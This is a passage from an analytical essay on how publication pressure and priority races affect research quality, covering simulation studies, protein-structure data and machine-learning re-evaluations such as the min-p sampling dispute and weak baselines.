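The conclusion therefore depends partly on how the program selects winners. A field that gave jobs to anyone with a respectable record would give less reward to careless researchers who got lucky. Smaldino and McElreath say they did not fully test how sensitive the results were to the parameter values they chose. They expect the decline as long as either negative results are harder to publish or less effort produces more output.

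In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation from its published description to check it. The original authors joined only later. The new version reproduced the main result but revealed a mistake in the old code. Each laboratory was supposed to have its own tendency to replicate other people's work, which its successors could inherit, but the old code always used the starting value of 1%.

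With the mistake corrected, replication rose to nearly 100% of investigations after about 730,000 periods, because it was an easy way to get published. Laboratories still had a reason to cut corners, since careless replications were quicker than careful ones. Effort eventually fell so low that careless new research was more rewarding than replication, and replication declined again. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the mistake.

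In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) also reproduced the original decline before using the simulation to study audits. These checks show that the result follows from the assumptions, but not that real laboratories meet them. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2021) changed one assumption by letting laboratories spend effort on theory, which helped them choose hypotheses more likely to be true. In their model, this could keep effort high and false positives low, even without replication.

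Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. Power stayed roughly flat over the decades, although statisticians had been complaining about it since 1962. This persistence of low power fits the idea that incentives discourage better methods, but it does not show the deterioration that the simulation predicts.

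They also cite figures on competition for jobs. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. These figures are good evidence that applicants in one field needed longer publication lists, but they don't show whether the applicants' papers got worse.

### Racing to be first

Scientists also compete to publish results first, because the first team gets most of the credit. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated this competition. In the simulation, scientists choose how much data to collect for each study. A larger sample makes the result more reliable but takes longer, which gives a rival more time to publish first. Later generations tend to copy the most successful scientists. Rewarding priority led the simulated population towards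 smaller samples and less reliable research.

Several small studies can have a better chance of detecting an effect than one large study that takes the same time. Suppose two scientists are looking for the same very small effect, and each can collect one observation per group per day. In 300 days, one scientist can run a single study with 300 observations per group, which has a 23% chance of detecting the effect. The other can run three studies with 100 observations per group. Each has an 11% chance of detecting the effect, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 30%.

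If setting up any study takes an extra 300 days, the first scientist can still run only three studies in 1,200 days and has the same 30% chance of success. The second can run two, with about a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. Tiokhin and colleagues likewise found that higher start-up costs led to larger samples. This is an argument for some bureaucracy, such as requiring scientists to register a plan before each study. Giving more credit to the team that finishes second also helped.

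Rewarding negative results made matters worse in their model. A small study often misses a real effect, and if journals reward negative results as much as positive ones, scientists have little reason to collect enough data to find it. In *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, an account of the project, Tiokhin suggests that such rewards will backfire unless somebody also controls the quality of the studies. A journal reviewer had complained that the main results were "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". This is a fair criticism of the finding that haste reduces sample sizes, but the effect of rewarding negative results surprised the modellers.

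Higginson and Munafò reached a similar conclusion about small studies with a different model. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility of the biomedical scientific process as a whole* reports that researchers in their model did best for themselves by seeking new findings with studies that had only 10% to 40% power.

Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, tested how racing affects people. They recruited 260 students to play a computer game with a grid of 25 covered tiles, each yellow or blue underneath. The students uncovered tiles one at a time and guessed which colour was in the majority, winning a point if right and losing one if wrong. Some played alone, while others played against the recorded performance of an earlier student and got nothing if that student had already guessed correctly.

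Students who faced a rival guessed sooner and made more mistakes. On the easiest grids in the basic version of the game, they uncovered about 4.8 tiles, compared with 7.9 for students playing alone, and their accuracy was 86% instead of 92%. In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile. The experiment found no evidence that competition made them work harder and solve these problems faster. Because some students were assigned to compete, the experiment is good evidence that competition caused these effects within the game. But a scientist has colleagues, reviewers and a reputation to consider, none of which affected the students.

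### Competition over protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, looked for the effect of racing in real research by studying structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that gives each structure standard quality scores. One score is the resolution, which measures how fine a detail the experiment could detect. Hill and Stein used these scores to judge how well a team had done the work without relying on citations, which also depend on how interesting the protein is.

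They expected scientists to race hardest over the proteins that would bring the most attention. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting its paper's citations from facts available before anyone had solved the structure. Their sample had 20,434 structures, each the first deposited for its protein, and 16,215 of these came from ordinary university and company laboratories.

Among these ordinary laboratories, Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, up from about 6%. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern also held when they compared projects by the same lead scientist.

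Important proteins might be harder to study, but adjusting for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the estimated quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein then compared the other laboratories with the structural-genomics consortia, publicly funded groups that set out to map a wide variety of proteins and had less reason to race. The consortia published papers about only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for the other laboratories.

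Quality also fell as potential rose in the consortia, but only by about 0.26 standard deviations between the low and high benchmarks, compared with about 0.65 in the ordinary laboratories. If difficulty explained the whole decline, it should have been just as large in both groups. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, roughly 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. By the same comparison, competition shortened the work by more than four months. They consider the quality estimate conservative because scientists in the consortia may also have cared somewhat about being first.

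The most direct comparison gives a much weaker result. Structures that two teams had actually raced to solve were only 0.018 standard deviations worse than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hill and Stein reply that actual races are a poor measure of the threat scientists feel, since a team may rush because it wrongly believes it has a rival, or take its time because it is unaware of a real one.

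To get around this problem, Hill and Stein used the fact that human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses. The extra competition was associated with about two months less work and quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. This method assumes that human proteins do not differ in any other way that affects quality. Hill and Stein checked the proteins' size and found the human ones slightly simpler, if anything, but size is not the only thing that makes a protein difficult, so the comparison with the consortia is more convincing.

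They also ran a survey experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those randomly chosen to be told that a rival was probably working on it expected to finish in 11 months, while those told they probably had no rival expected to take 17. The first group also planned fewer checks, such as repeating the main experiment, but this difference was much smaller, at 3.4% on an overall index. A larger survey, with 8,237 replies from several sciences, gave broadly similar results, but it did not include computer scientists, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied.

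Later teams made up most of the lost quality by studying the same proteins again. This is expensive because improving a structure usually requires a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

This is the best evidence here that competition can make honest scientists do worse work. But it concerns the race to be first with an important result, not pressure to publish many papers. It also doesn't measure overstatement, since a team can accurately report the resolution of a blurry structure.

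### Fanelli's conflicting results

Daniele Fanelli, who studies bias and misconduct in science, tested the effects of publication pressure in several ways and got different results. *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?* (2010) examined 1,316 papers from the United States that tested a hypothesis. Papers were more likely to report support for the hypothesis if their authors worked in states that produced more academic papers per head. One would expect this if pressure encouraged scientists to find positive results or hide negative ones. But Fanelli acknowledged that the pattern could also arise because the most productive universities employ better scientists, whose hypotheses are more often right.

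In 2015, Fanelli, Rodrigo Costas and Vincent Larivière compared researchers who wrote 611 retracted papers with researchers who wrote other papers in the same journals. Productive researchers were less likely to have a paper retracted, as were researchers in countries where people believe the pressure to publish is high. This largely contradicted the idea that such pressure is a major cause of misconduct. Other incentives did seem to matter, since retractions were more common in countries that pay scientists cash for publications. They were also more common among early-career researchers.

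Fanelli, Costas and John Ioannidis studied exaggeration more directly in *Meta-assessment of bias in science* (2017). They used a large sample of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies of the same question. An effect much larger than those in the other studies may well be exaggerated. Overall, authors who published a lot were not more likely to report inflated effects, but early-career researchers were. Small studies also tended to overestimate effects.

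These results fit poorly with Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, in which careless methods spread only if careless laboratories publish more. If that were the main influence on real science, the most productive authors should be among the least reliable, but the 2017 study did not find this.

However, the number of papers someone publishes is a poor measure of how much pressure they feel. A professor with a permanent job and a large team may publish thirty papers a year under little pressure, while a junior researcher with two papers and an expiring contract may be under a great deal. Pressure could explain the results for early-career researchers, but inexperience could explain them just as well. Retractions mostly reflect discovered misconduct, so they are a poor guide to honest corner-cutting. Fanelli's later studies are good evidence against a simple link between high output and bad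 science, but weaker evidence about the effects of pressure.

### How well the findings fit machine learning

Several of the simulations' assumptions fit machine learning. Its conferences have fixed deadlines, so an author who skips the slower experiments can submit more papers. Credit goes to whoever reports an improvement first, and reviewers prefer methods that beat the previous best result.

Smaldino and McElreath's false positives also have a close equivalent in machine learning, which is a new method that appears to beat the baseline but is no better. The student who tried forty combinations of settings for a new bird-recognition method and ran the baseline once could easily produce one. If the methods are equally good and scores vary at random with the settings, each of the 41 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new method will appear to win 40 times out of 41.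 That is a false-positive rate of 98%, higher than that of the most careless laboratory in the simulation. The true rate would probably be lower, because default settings are usually better than settings chosen at random. Still, the student could get this result without doing anything that felt like cheating.

Hill and Stein name three conditions under which competition should damage quality in other fields:

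- Researchers must agree on which projects are promising.
- Coming second must be costly.
- Quality must depend on steady work more than on sudden breakthroughs.

Benchmarks help machine-learning researchers agree on what counts as success, and careful comparisons take steady work. It is harder to judge how much researchers lose by coming second. They can post a preprint within hours of finishing, which protects their claim to priority during months of review. But rivals can post just as quickly, so preprints may only move the race to an earlier date.

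Other features of machine learning should make false claims easier to catch. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that scientists replicate less than 1% of psychological research, and Hill and Stein put the cost of repeating a typical protein structure at $120,000. A machine-learning researcher can often download another team's code and run it on the same public benchmark for far less. Researchers also benefit from doing so, because they need earlier methods as baselines for their own papers. A method that works badly may also lose users whatever its paper claims, an effect that the simulations of laboratories do not include.

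Re-running shared code catches only some faults, however. To find out whether the bird student's method was better, another researcher would have to tune the baseline, which could take another forty runs. Few academic groups can afford this with the largest models. The simulated laboratories also lost 100 times the credit they had earned for a result if it later failed, whereas a machine-learning author whose gain disappears under better tuning can usually keep the paper on their publication list. Researchers who reuse shared code can pick up a badly tuned baseline as easily as careful testing.

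Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, built a model closer to the machine-learning conferences by including reviewers as well as authors. Authors choose between work designed to get accepted and more exploratory work. Reviewers choose between checking papers carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality. If y is the share of reviews that are superficial, the advantage to an author of doing acceptance-oriented work is

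α + βy

where α is the advantage when all reviews are careful and β measures how much superficial reviewing adds to it. (This α has nothing to do with the false-positive rate.) If x is the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work, the advantage to a reviewer of reviewing superficially is

γ + κx

This can increase with x because acceptance-oriented work may be quicker to produce, which leaves reviewers with more papers to get through.

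Suppose α and γ are both −1, while β and κ are both 2. Acceptance-oriented work is then the better strategy for authors once more than half of reviews are superficial, and superficial reviewing is the better strategy for reviewers once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work. If both shares start at 60%, they will rise towards 100%, but if both start at 40%, they will fall towards zero. The same rules can therefore produce a careful field or a careless one, depending on where it starts. Once a field is careless, changing the incentives for only one group may not be enough to make it careful. The numbers are illustrative, so Liu and colleagues show how a field could get stuck in this way, but not that any conference has.

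Shaw and colleagues describe a similar loop in software engineering. University rankings reward papers at selective conferences, so academics submit more of them, which increases the reviewing load. Academics then have less time to read one another's work and count papers instead. More than half of the researchers in the survey they report said that some part of the publication system was not working well, and complaints included the emphasis on quantity over quality. In a broader survey of scientists, *The culture of scientific research* found that 77% considered competition for jobs and promotions very intense. Of those who commented on the effects of competition, 29% mentioned problems such as rushing, less rigorous methods or corner-cutting.

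Both surveys record opinions, and neither tests whether people under more pressure write worse papers. To test this in machine learning, researchers could adapt Hill and Stein's design by comparing how thoroughly baselines are tuned by academics who need publications and by company researchers who do not. They would have to allow for computing power, since company researchers may run more experiments only because their company can pay for them.

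## Re-running published results, 2017 to 2025

Researchers can test one part of the complaint without knowing anyone's motives. They take a published method that outperformed others, tune all the methods equally and measure how much of the gain remains. Since 2017 several groups have done this, in areas as different as film recommendations and fluid dynamics, and they often found that very little of the gain remained.

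### Old methods with better settings

A language model estimates how likely each word is to come next in text. In the mid-2010s researchers usually built language models from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from 1997, and kept publishing new designs with better scores. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom used the same large-scale automatic search to choose settings for the standard LSTM and some popular newer designs. The standard LSTM outperformed the newer models and set a new state of the art on two common collections of text. Lipton and Steinhardt later used this paper as an example.

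A second team reached a similar result that summer. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) reports that an ordinary LSTM improved on the best published perplexity scores for the same two collections, by about 1 unit and 0.1 units. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better. The models used for comparison included one with a far more complex network component that a program had designed. The two teams used different training techniques, so it is unlikely that either result came from a lucky choice of settings.

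In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The results can depend heavily on the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), the two averages could look as if they came from different statistical distributions. All the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

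There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so in a few of them the difference between the groups will look significant by luck. The experiment shows that an author could report such a difference, but it doesn't measure how often authors do. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) points out that several well-known code collections included a routine for finding the best seed, which gave some authors the means to select favourable runs.

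In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach studied recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They tried to re-run 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences and, with reasonable effort, succeeded with only seven. Six of the seven often lost to simple techniques, such as recommending items that people with similar tastes had liked. The seventh beat the simple techniques but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. In a larger study two years later, the team re-ran 12 neural methods and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of them.

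Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a user can find, for instance, other photographs of the same bird species. Papers in this area had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim checked these claims in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). They found that some authors had run their new method on a more powerful network than the older methods had used, and that many had chosen their settings using scores on the test images. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and the same amount of automatic tuning, and kept the test images out of the tuning, the improvements over the years were marginal at best.

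### How unequal tuning produces a gain

Much of what these teams found comes down to the bird student's mistake of tuning the new method far more than the baseline. To see how large a gain this can produce, suppose two methods are equally good. Each scores 80% on average, and the scores vary from one setting to the next in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The expected best score rises with the number of attempts:

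| Settings tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 4 | 81.0% |
| 20 | 81.9% |
| 40 | 82.2% |

An author who tries forty settings for the new method and one for the baseline can expect the new method to lead by 2.2 points even if the two are equally good. If the author tries twenty settings for the baseline, the expected lead falls to 0.3 points. The baseline therefore needs a serious attempt at tuning, though not exactly as much effort as the new method. Choosing the best of several random seeds inflates the lead in the same way.

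Authors may copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper instead of tuning the baseline themselves. This saves computing time, but the score reflects only the tuning done years ago. A reviewer who sees only the final table cannot tell how many attempts went into each number.

Reinforcement-learning researchers were slow to absorb the warnings of 2017. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues examined more than 16 prominent publications, some of them six years old, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements that earlier papers had claimed. In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe this work as valuable but late, because the field had already spent years building on a false impression of progress. The 2021 work did win an award, so conferences have sometimes rewarded this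 kind of criticism.

### Weak baselines for fluid equations

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim, surveys a body of claims about using machine learning to solve the equations that describe how air, water and other fluids move. Standard numerical methods can take a long time to solve these equations, so many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster.

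A fair comparison between a neural network and a standard numerical solver requires an efficient solver, and both methods must reach the same accuracy or run for the same time. If a solver divides a flat surface into a grid, doubling the width of the squares cuts their number to a quarter. The solver can often take time steps twice as long as well, so it does about an eighth of the work. Squares four times as wide cut the work by a factor of about 64. A neural network that is 50 times faster than the solver on a fine grid may therefore be slower than the solver on a coarse grid that is as accurate as the network.

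McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method on a fluid problem. They judged that 60 of these (79%) had used a weak baseline. Most of the articles therefore did not give adequate evidence for their main claim, though some of the claims could still be true, since the networks might also have beaten a strong baseline.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs of two kinds of reporting bias. Researchers seemed to leave out problems on which their method did badly, and studies with disappointing results seemed to go unpublished. McGreivy and Hakim attributed this to researchers' freedom in designing comparisons and to a general preference for positive results. Ignorance may also explain the weak baselines, since a machine-learning specialist may not know which numerical solver an expert in fluids would choose.

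### Doubtful gains in mathematical reasoning

By 2025 many groups were using reinforcement learning to improve language models' mathematical reasoning, and the old problems with seeds and baselines returned. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested recent methods and found that scores depended on the seed, the wording of the prompt, and even the computer and software that ran the test.

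One reason is that the tests were small. A popular one, AIME 2024, consists of 30 questions from a competition for American school pupils, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a one-in-three chance of answering each question correctly, its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of nearly 9 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between random seeds. Averaging ten runs would cut the standard deviation by about two thirds.

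Under uniform test conditions, most of the reinforcement-learning approaches gave only modest gains, far smaller than earlier papers had claimed. Training models on worked examples gave more dependable improvements. Some gains therefore remained under the same conditions, which makes the negative findings more credible.

In the 2025 web post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu examined seven popular papers, some of which reported that models improved after training on a single example or even with random rewards. They compared the papers' scores for the models before training with scores from the models' makers and from other standard tests. In most of the papers, the starting scores were much too low. In several, the trained model did worse than the properly tested original.

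A model's starting score can be too low because the test cuts off long answers or the scoring program rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. Training may then teach the model to fit the test's format, which raises the score without improving its mathematics. Chandak and colleagues mostly compared published numbers and did not repeat the training, so their work casts doubt on the claims but does not show how much each method helps. Their post is also not fully independent of the earlier study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, because Prabhu worked on both and the post used that study's scores. Both concern fairly small models with public weights, and neither casts doubt on the much larger gains that leading companies had obtained from reinforcement learning.

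### How min-p sampling works

The most detailed dispute concerns *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a new way of choosing words from a language model's predictions. ICLR gave the paper an oral presentation in 2025, a slot reserved for roughly the top 1% of submissions, and its review scores were the 18th highest that year.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a probability, and a sampler then picks one. Users can raise the temperature to make unlikely tokens more probable. This makes the text more varied, but it eventually produces nonsense. Basic sampling draws from all the tokens, while top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%.

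Min-p sampling sets a threshold that depends on how confident the model is. If p_max is the probability of the likeliest token and p_base is a number the user chooses, the sampler keeps every token with a probability of at least

p_base × p_max

Suppose the five likeliest tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p sampling with a total of 90% keeps the first three. Min-p sampling with p_base at 0.1 has a threshold of 8%, so it keeps only the first. If the likeliest token had a probability of 10%, the threshold would fall to 1% and many more tokens could pass. Nguyen and colleagues argued that this gives a model more tokens to choose from when there are many good ways to continue, and fewer when there is only one.

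A doctoral student at Stanford spent three months trying to improve on min-p sampling and came to suspect that selective reporting could make almost any sampler look best. This led to *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), which re-examined the four kinds of evidence in the original min-p paper: ratings by people, benchmark scores, ratings by another language model, and figures on the method's adoption by programmers.

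### Four claims for min-p

For the first claim, Nguyen and colleagues asked people to rate stories for quality and diversity at three temperatures and two diversity settings. After removing participants who failed attention checks, they had 54 sets of ratings. They reported that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings". They had also collected ratings for basic sampling, a third of the total, but did not mention them in the version that reviewers saw, and added them after Schaeffer and colleagues asked.

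Schaeffer and colleagues focused on the high-diversity setting and tested min-p separately against each of the two other samplers, for each temperature and each measure. Five of the twelve comparisons favoured min-p at the usual 5% significance level. But with twelve tests, chance alone will often produce at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Only one comparison was significant at the corrected level of about 0.4%.

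The claim about top-p does hold for the averages. Min-p scored higher than top-p on both measures at every temperature and setting, and in the high-diversity setting it also averaged higher than basic sampling every time. Separate small tests that fail to reach significance do not show that two samplers are equal. However, in the low-diversity setting, top-p used a total probability of only 10%, which leaves the model very little choice, and basic sampling beat min-p in four of the six comparisons. All the participants also read the same three stories for each condition, so even a significant difference might reflect those stories rather than the sampler.

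Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second study. They explained that their first software had applied the temperature after removing the unlikely tokens, which weakened the effect of both top-p and min-p. In the new study, they corrected the order, used more typical settings and showed participants one full story per condition. The average quality ratings out of 10 were:

| Temperature | Top-p total; min-p threshold | Basic | Top-p | Min-p |
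|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9; 0.1 | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 |
| 1 | 0.95; 0.05 | 7.20 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 0.9; 0.1 | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 0.95; 0.05 | 1.30 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 0.9; 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 |
| 3 | 0.95; 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

Min-p clearly helped in two of the high-temperature conditions, where the other samplers produced gibberish. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that nobody would choose those conditions, because every sampler did better at a temperature of 1. A high temperature could still be worth using if it made the stories more diverse, but the two sides disagree about one of the diversity ratings. The revised paper gives min-p a rating of 7.80 at a temperature of 2 and a threshold of 0.05, the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues say the published data give 5.80, which would be lower than the rating at a temperature of 1.

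The second claim was that min-p "achieves superior performance across benchmarks and temperatures". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p at a temperature of 1.5. But at a temperature of 0.7, top-p was slightly ahead, with 36.1% against 35.2%. At temperatures near zero, where both did best with their usual settings, min-p reached 40.3% and top-p 40.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The other benchmark, GPQA, has four answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%. At high temperatures, the same model scored about 25% with min-p and far less with top-p.

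Schaeffer and colleagues tested 18 versions of nine models on GSM8K, using four samplers, 31 temperatures and three seeds. They tried six settings for each sampler except basic sampling, which has only a temperature. The runs took about 6,000 hours on a powerful graphics processor. To give each sampler equal tuning, they repeatedly drew the same number of configurations for each and recorded the best score. In a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 versions and that top-p did better for the other three.

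Nguyen and colleagues objected that this experiment used the wrong prompt format for most of the models. The critics had copied that format from the original team's notebook. When they repeated the experiment with the standard format, they got nearly the same results, except that min-p now did better for two of the versions. This is strong evidence that min-p does not generally raise the best score a model can reach on these problems. It is weaker evidence about creative writing, and it does not rebut Nguyen and colleagues' defence that many users pick a temperature first and then want the best sampler for it.

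The third claim relied on another language model, which judged creative writing by comparing each sampler's text with text from basic sampling. At a temperature of 1, Nguyen and colleagues reported win rates of 52.01% for min-p and 50.07% for top-p. They had tried more than one threshold for each sampler, and reported the higher score for min-p but the lower one for top-p. Min-p's lower score was 50.14%, and top-p's higher score was 50.43%. Reporting these scores made the gap look larger, but every figure had a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so none of these differences means much. The revised paper gives 50.43% for top-p.

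It also highlights a win rate of 56.54% for min-p at a temperature of 1.5. A second run in the same paper, apparently identical except for its seed, scored 52.86%, slightly below the 53.18% that the paper gives for basic sampling at that temperature. The critics also found that Nguyen and colleagues had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for basic sampling. In the bell-curve example, going from 20 attempts to 40 adds only 0.3 points, but going from 4 to 40 adds more than a point, so the unequal tuning matters most in the comparison with basic sampling.

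The fourth claim, about adoption, was the weakest. In the version that reviewers read, Nguyen and colleagues said that more than 54,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, were using min-p, and that users had given these projects 1.1 million stars. Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of the leading language-model projects and got only 453,000. Nguyen and colleagues explained that they had searched GitHub for the method's name, which produced many false matches, and withdrew both figures. Yet three of the four reviewers and the area chair had praised the method's adoption. The revised paper cites the popularity of large software packages that include min-p. The critics object that this credits min-p with the popularity of the packages as a whole.

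### After the critique

Nguyen and colleagues revised much of their evidence but kept most of their conclusions. In the revised paper, they thank Schaeffer and Kazdan and cite other developers who, they report, confirmed that min-p helps at medium and high temperatures. They still conclude that min-p "consistently outperforms existing methods in both quality and diversity", which is broader than the evidence supports. A claim that min-p keeps text readable at temperatures where other samplers fail would have fitted the results well.

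Some of the changes came after ICLR had finished reviewing the paper. Schaeffer objected that no reviewer had checked them and that a public comment from the original team was incomplete. In a later essay, *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (2026), Schaeffer says that ICLR's organisers advised the critics to post their own comment, that conferences rejected the critique more than once, and that ICML referred a version of it for an ethics review in 2026. One reviewer thought it wrong to single out one paper, and others suggested a less prominent venue. This is one side's account of those decisions.

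The essay also traces the effect on a later paper, which won a best-paper award at NeurIPS in 2025. The paper used min-p to test whether a different sampler could make language models' answers less alike. Min-p did not, and the paper recommended changing how models are trained. Schaeffer objects that min-p had never been shown to increase diversity, so the result is weak evidence about samplers in general.

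An ICLR oral in 2026 then proposed "p-less" sampling and used min-p as one of its main baselines. In its headline results, the older samplers ran only at their default settings. When its authors tried more settings for one model, top-p almost matched p-less, scoring 0.264 to p-less's 0.267 on a measure that combines accuracy over a range of temperatures.

Schaeffer's wording sometimes goes too far. The essay calls the adoption figures "fabricated", but the evidence points to a careless search. It also states that min-p does not increase diversity, although the largest experiment in the critique measured only accuracy. It would be safer to say that nobody had shown an increase.

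### The NeurIPS reproducibility programme

Conference organisers had tried to prevent some of these problems several years earlier. Joelle Pineau, who had worked with Henderson on random seeds, led a programme at NeurIPS in 2019 and described it with colleagues in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2021). It had three parts:

- Authors filled in a checklist when they submitted a paper, saying whether they had described such things as their data, their settings and the number of runs.
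- The organisers expected authors of accepted papers to share their code but did not require it.
- In a reproducibility challenge, volunteers, many of them students, chose accepted papers and tried to reproduce the results.

The clearest change was in code sharing, which rose from fewer than half of accepted papers in 2018 to nearly three quarters in 2019. The programme had no comparison group, and sharing code was already becoming more common, so the policy may not explain the whole increase. The checklist results were less encouraging. For 36% of the papers, authors said that error bars, which show how uncertain a result is, did not apply to their work. About a third of reviewers who answered the question said the checklist had helped them judge a paper.

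Shared code is also not always easy to run. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position: More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, examined 1,008 code repositories linked from ICML 2024 papers. They found that 95% had an introductory file, but only 39.2% had one of the two standard files listing the other software the code needs. Repositories from NeurIPS papers were no more likely to have these standard files, although NeurIPS asks authors to provide them. The 39.2% figure may slightly understate how many repositories list the software they need, because authors can list it elsewhere.

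Code that runs perfectly still only repeats the authors' own comparison, which may be unfair. Sharing code and data can still help critics. Schaeffer and colleagues discovered the missing ratings for basic sampling because Nguyen and colleagues had published their data, but by then Nguyen's paper had been accepted with some of the year's highest scores. A checklist can cover whether authors reported their settings, but somebody still has to judge whether the comparison was fair.

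### Suspect areas and other explanations

All these teams had reason to suspect a problem before they began, so nobody can combine their results into a rate for machine learning as a whole. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (six in seven) and McGreivy and Hakim (60 in 76) gathered their papers systematically, so their figures are better evidence than a few striking examples. But each figure describes only one area. The first also leaves out the 11 recommenders the team could not re-run, and the second covers only articles that claimed to beat a standard method.

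Re-runs may suffer from the same bias as the papers they criticise. A team that spends months confirming an earlier result has less to announce than one that overturns it, so failed replications may be easier to publish than successful ones. Critics can also make mistakes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues describe a case in which researchers published a refutation of a method for protecting image classifiers against deliberately misleading pictures, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims.

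The re-runs show that unsupported gains can get through peer review, even in papers that receive honours. The min-p paper is one example. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also cite an award-winning ICML 2022 paper on protecting the privacy of training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that its method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline. The problem recurred from 2017 to 2025, but the studies covered different areas and used different standards, so they cannot show whether it became more common.

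The re-runs also provide little evidence about why it happened, because none of them compared authors who needed publications with authors who did not. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues blame the pressure to publish record scores quickly. Schaeffer adds that authors risk almost nothing by claiming too much, and knows of no award-winning machine-learning conference paper retracted for unsupported claims.

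The min-p paper does not fit neatly into the usual account of academic pressure. Andrew Baker, an independent researcher, had the original idea and shared it with hobbyists before there was a paper. The team describes the work as a passion project that belonged to no institution. An oral presentation at ICLR may still have mattered a great deal to some members, but enthusiasm for their own invention could also explain why they tuned min-p more than rival methods.

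## Scientific debt: the idea and its test cases, 2018 to 2025

The re-runs mostly tested whether a new method was really better than an old one. Even when it is, nobody may know why, because its inventors changed several things at once and never tested them separately. Some researchers call this gap "scientific debt": a field publishes better results but puts off finding out what caused them, which creates problems later.

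### From software to science

"Scientific debt" adapts "technical debt", a metaphor from programming. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing the first version of a program to going into debt. He wrote that a little debt speeds up development if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. If they don't, every minute they spend on the flawed code "counts as interest on that debt" (reproduced in Cutter's *Ward Cunningham*). In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham recalled coining the metaphor to explain how his team was restructuring a product called WyCash.

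*Technical Debt* (2019), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives the example of a new feature that would take four days to add to tidy code but takes six because the code is confusing. The extra two days are the interest on the debt, and the programmers will lose time again on the next feature unless they tidy the code.

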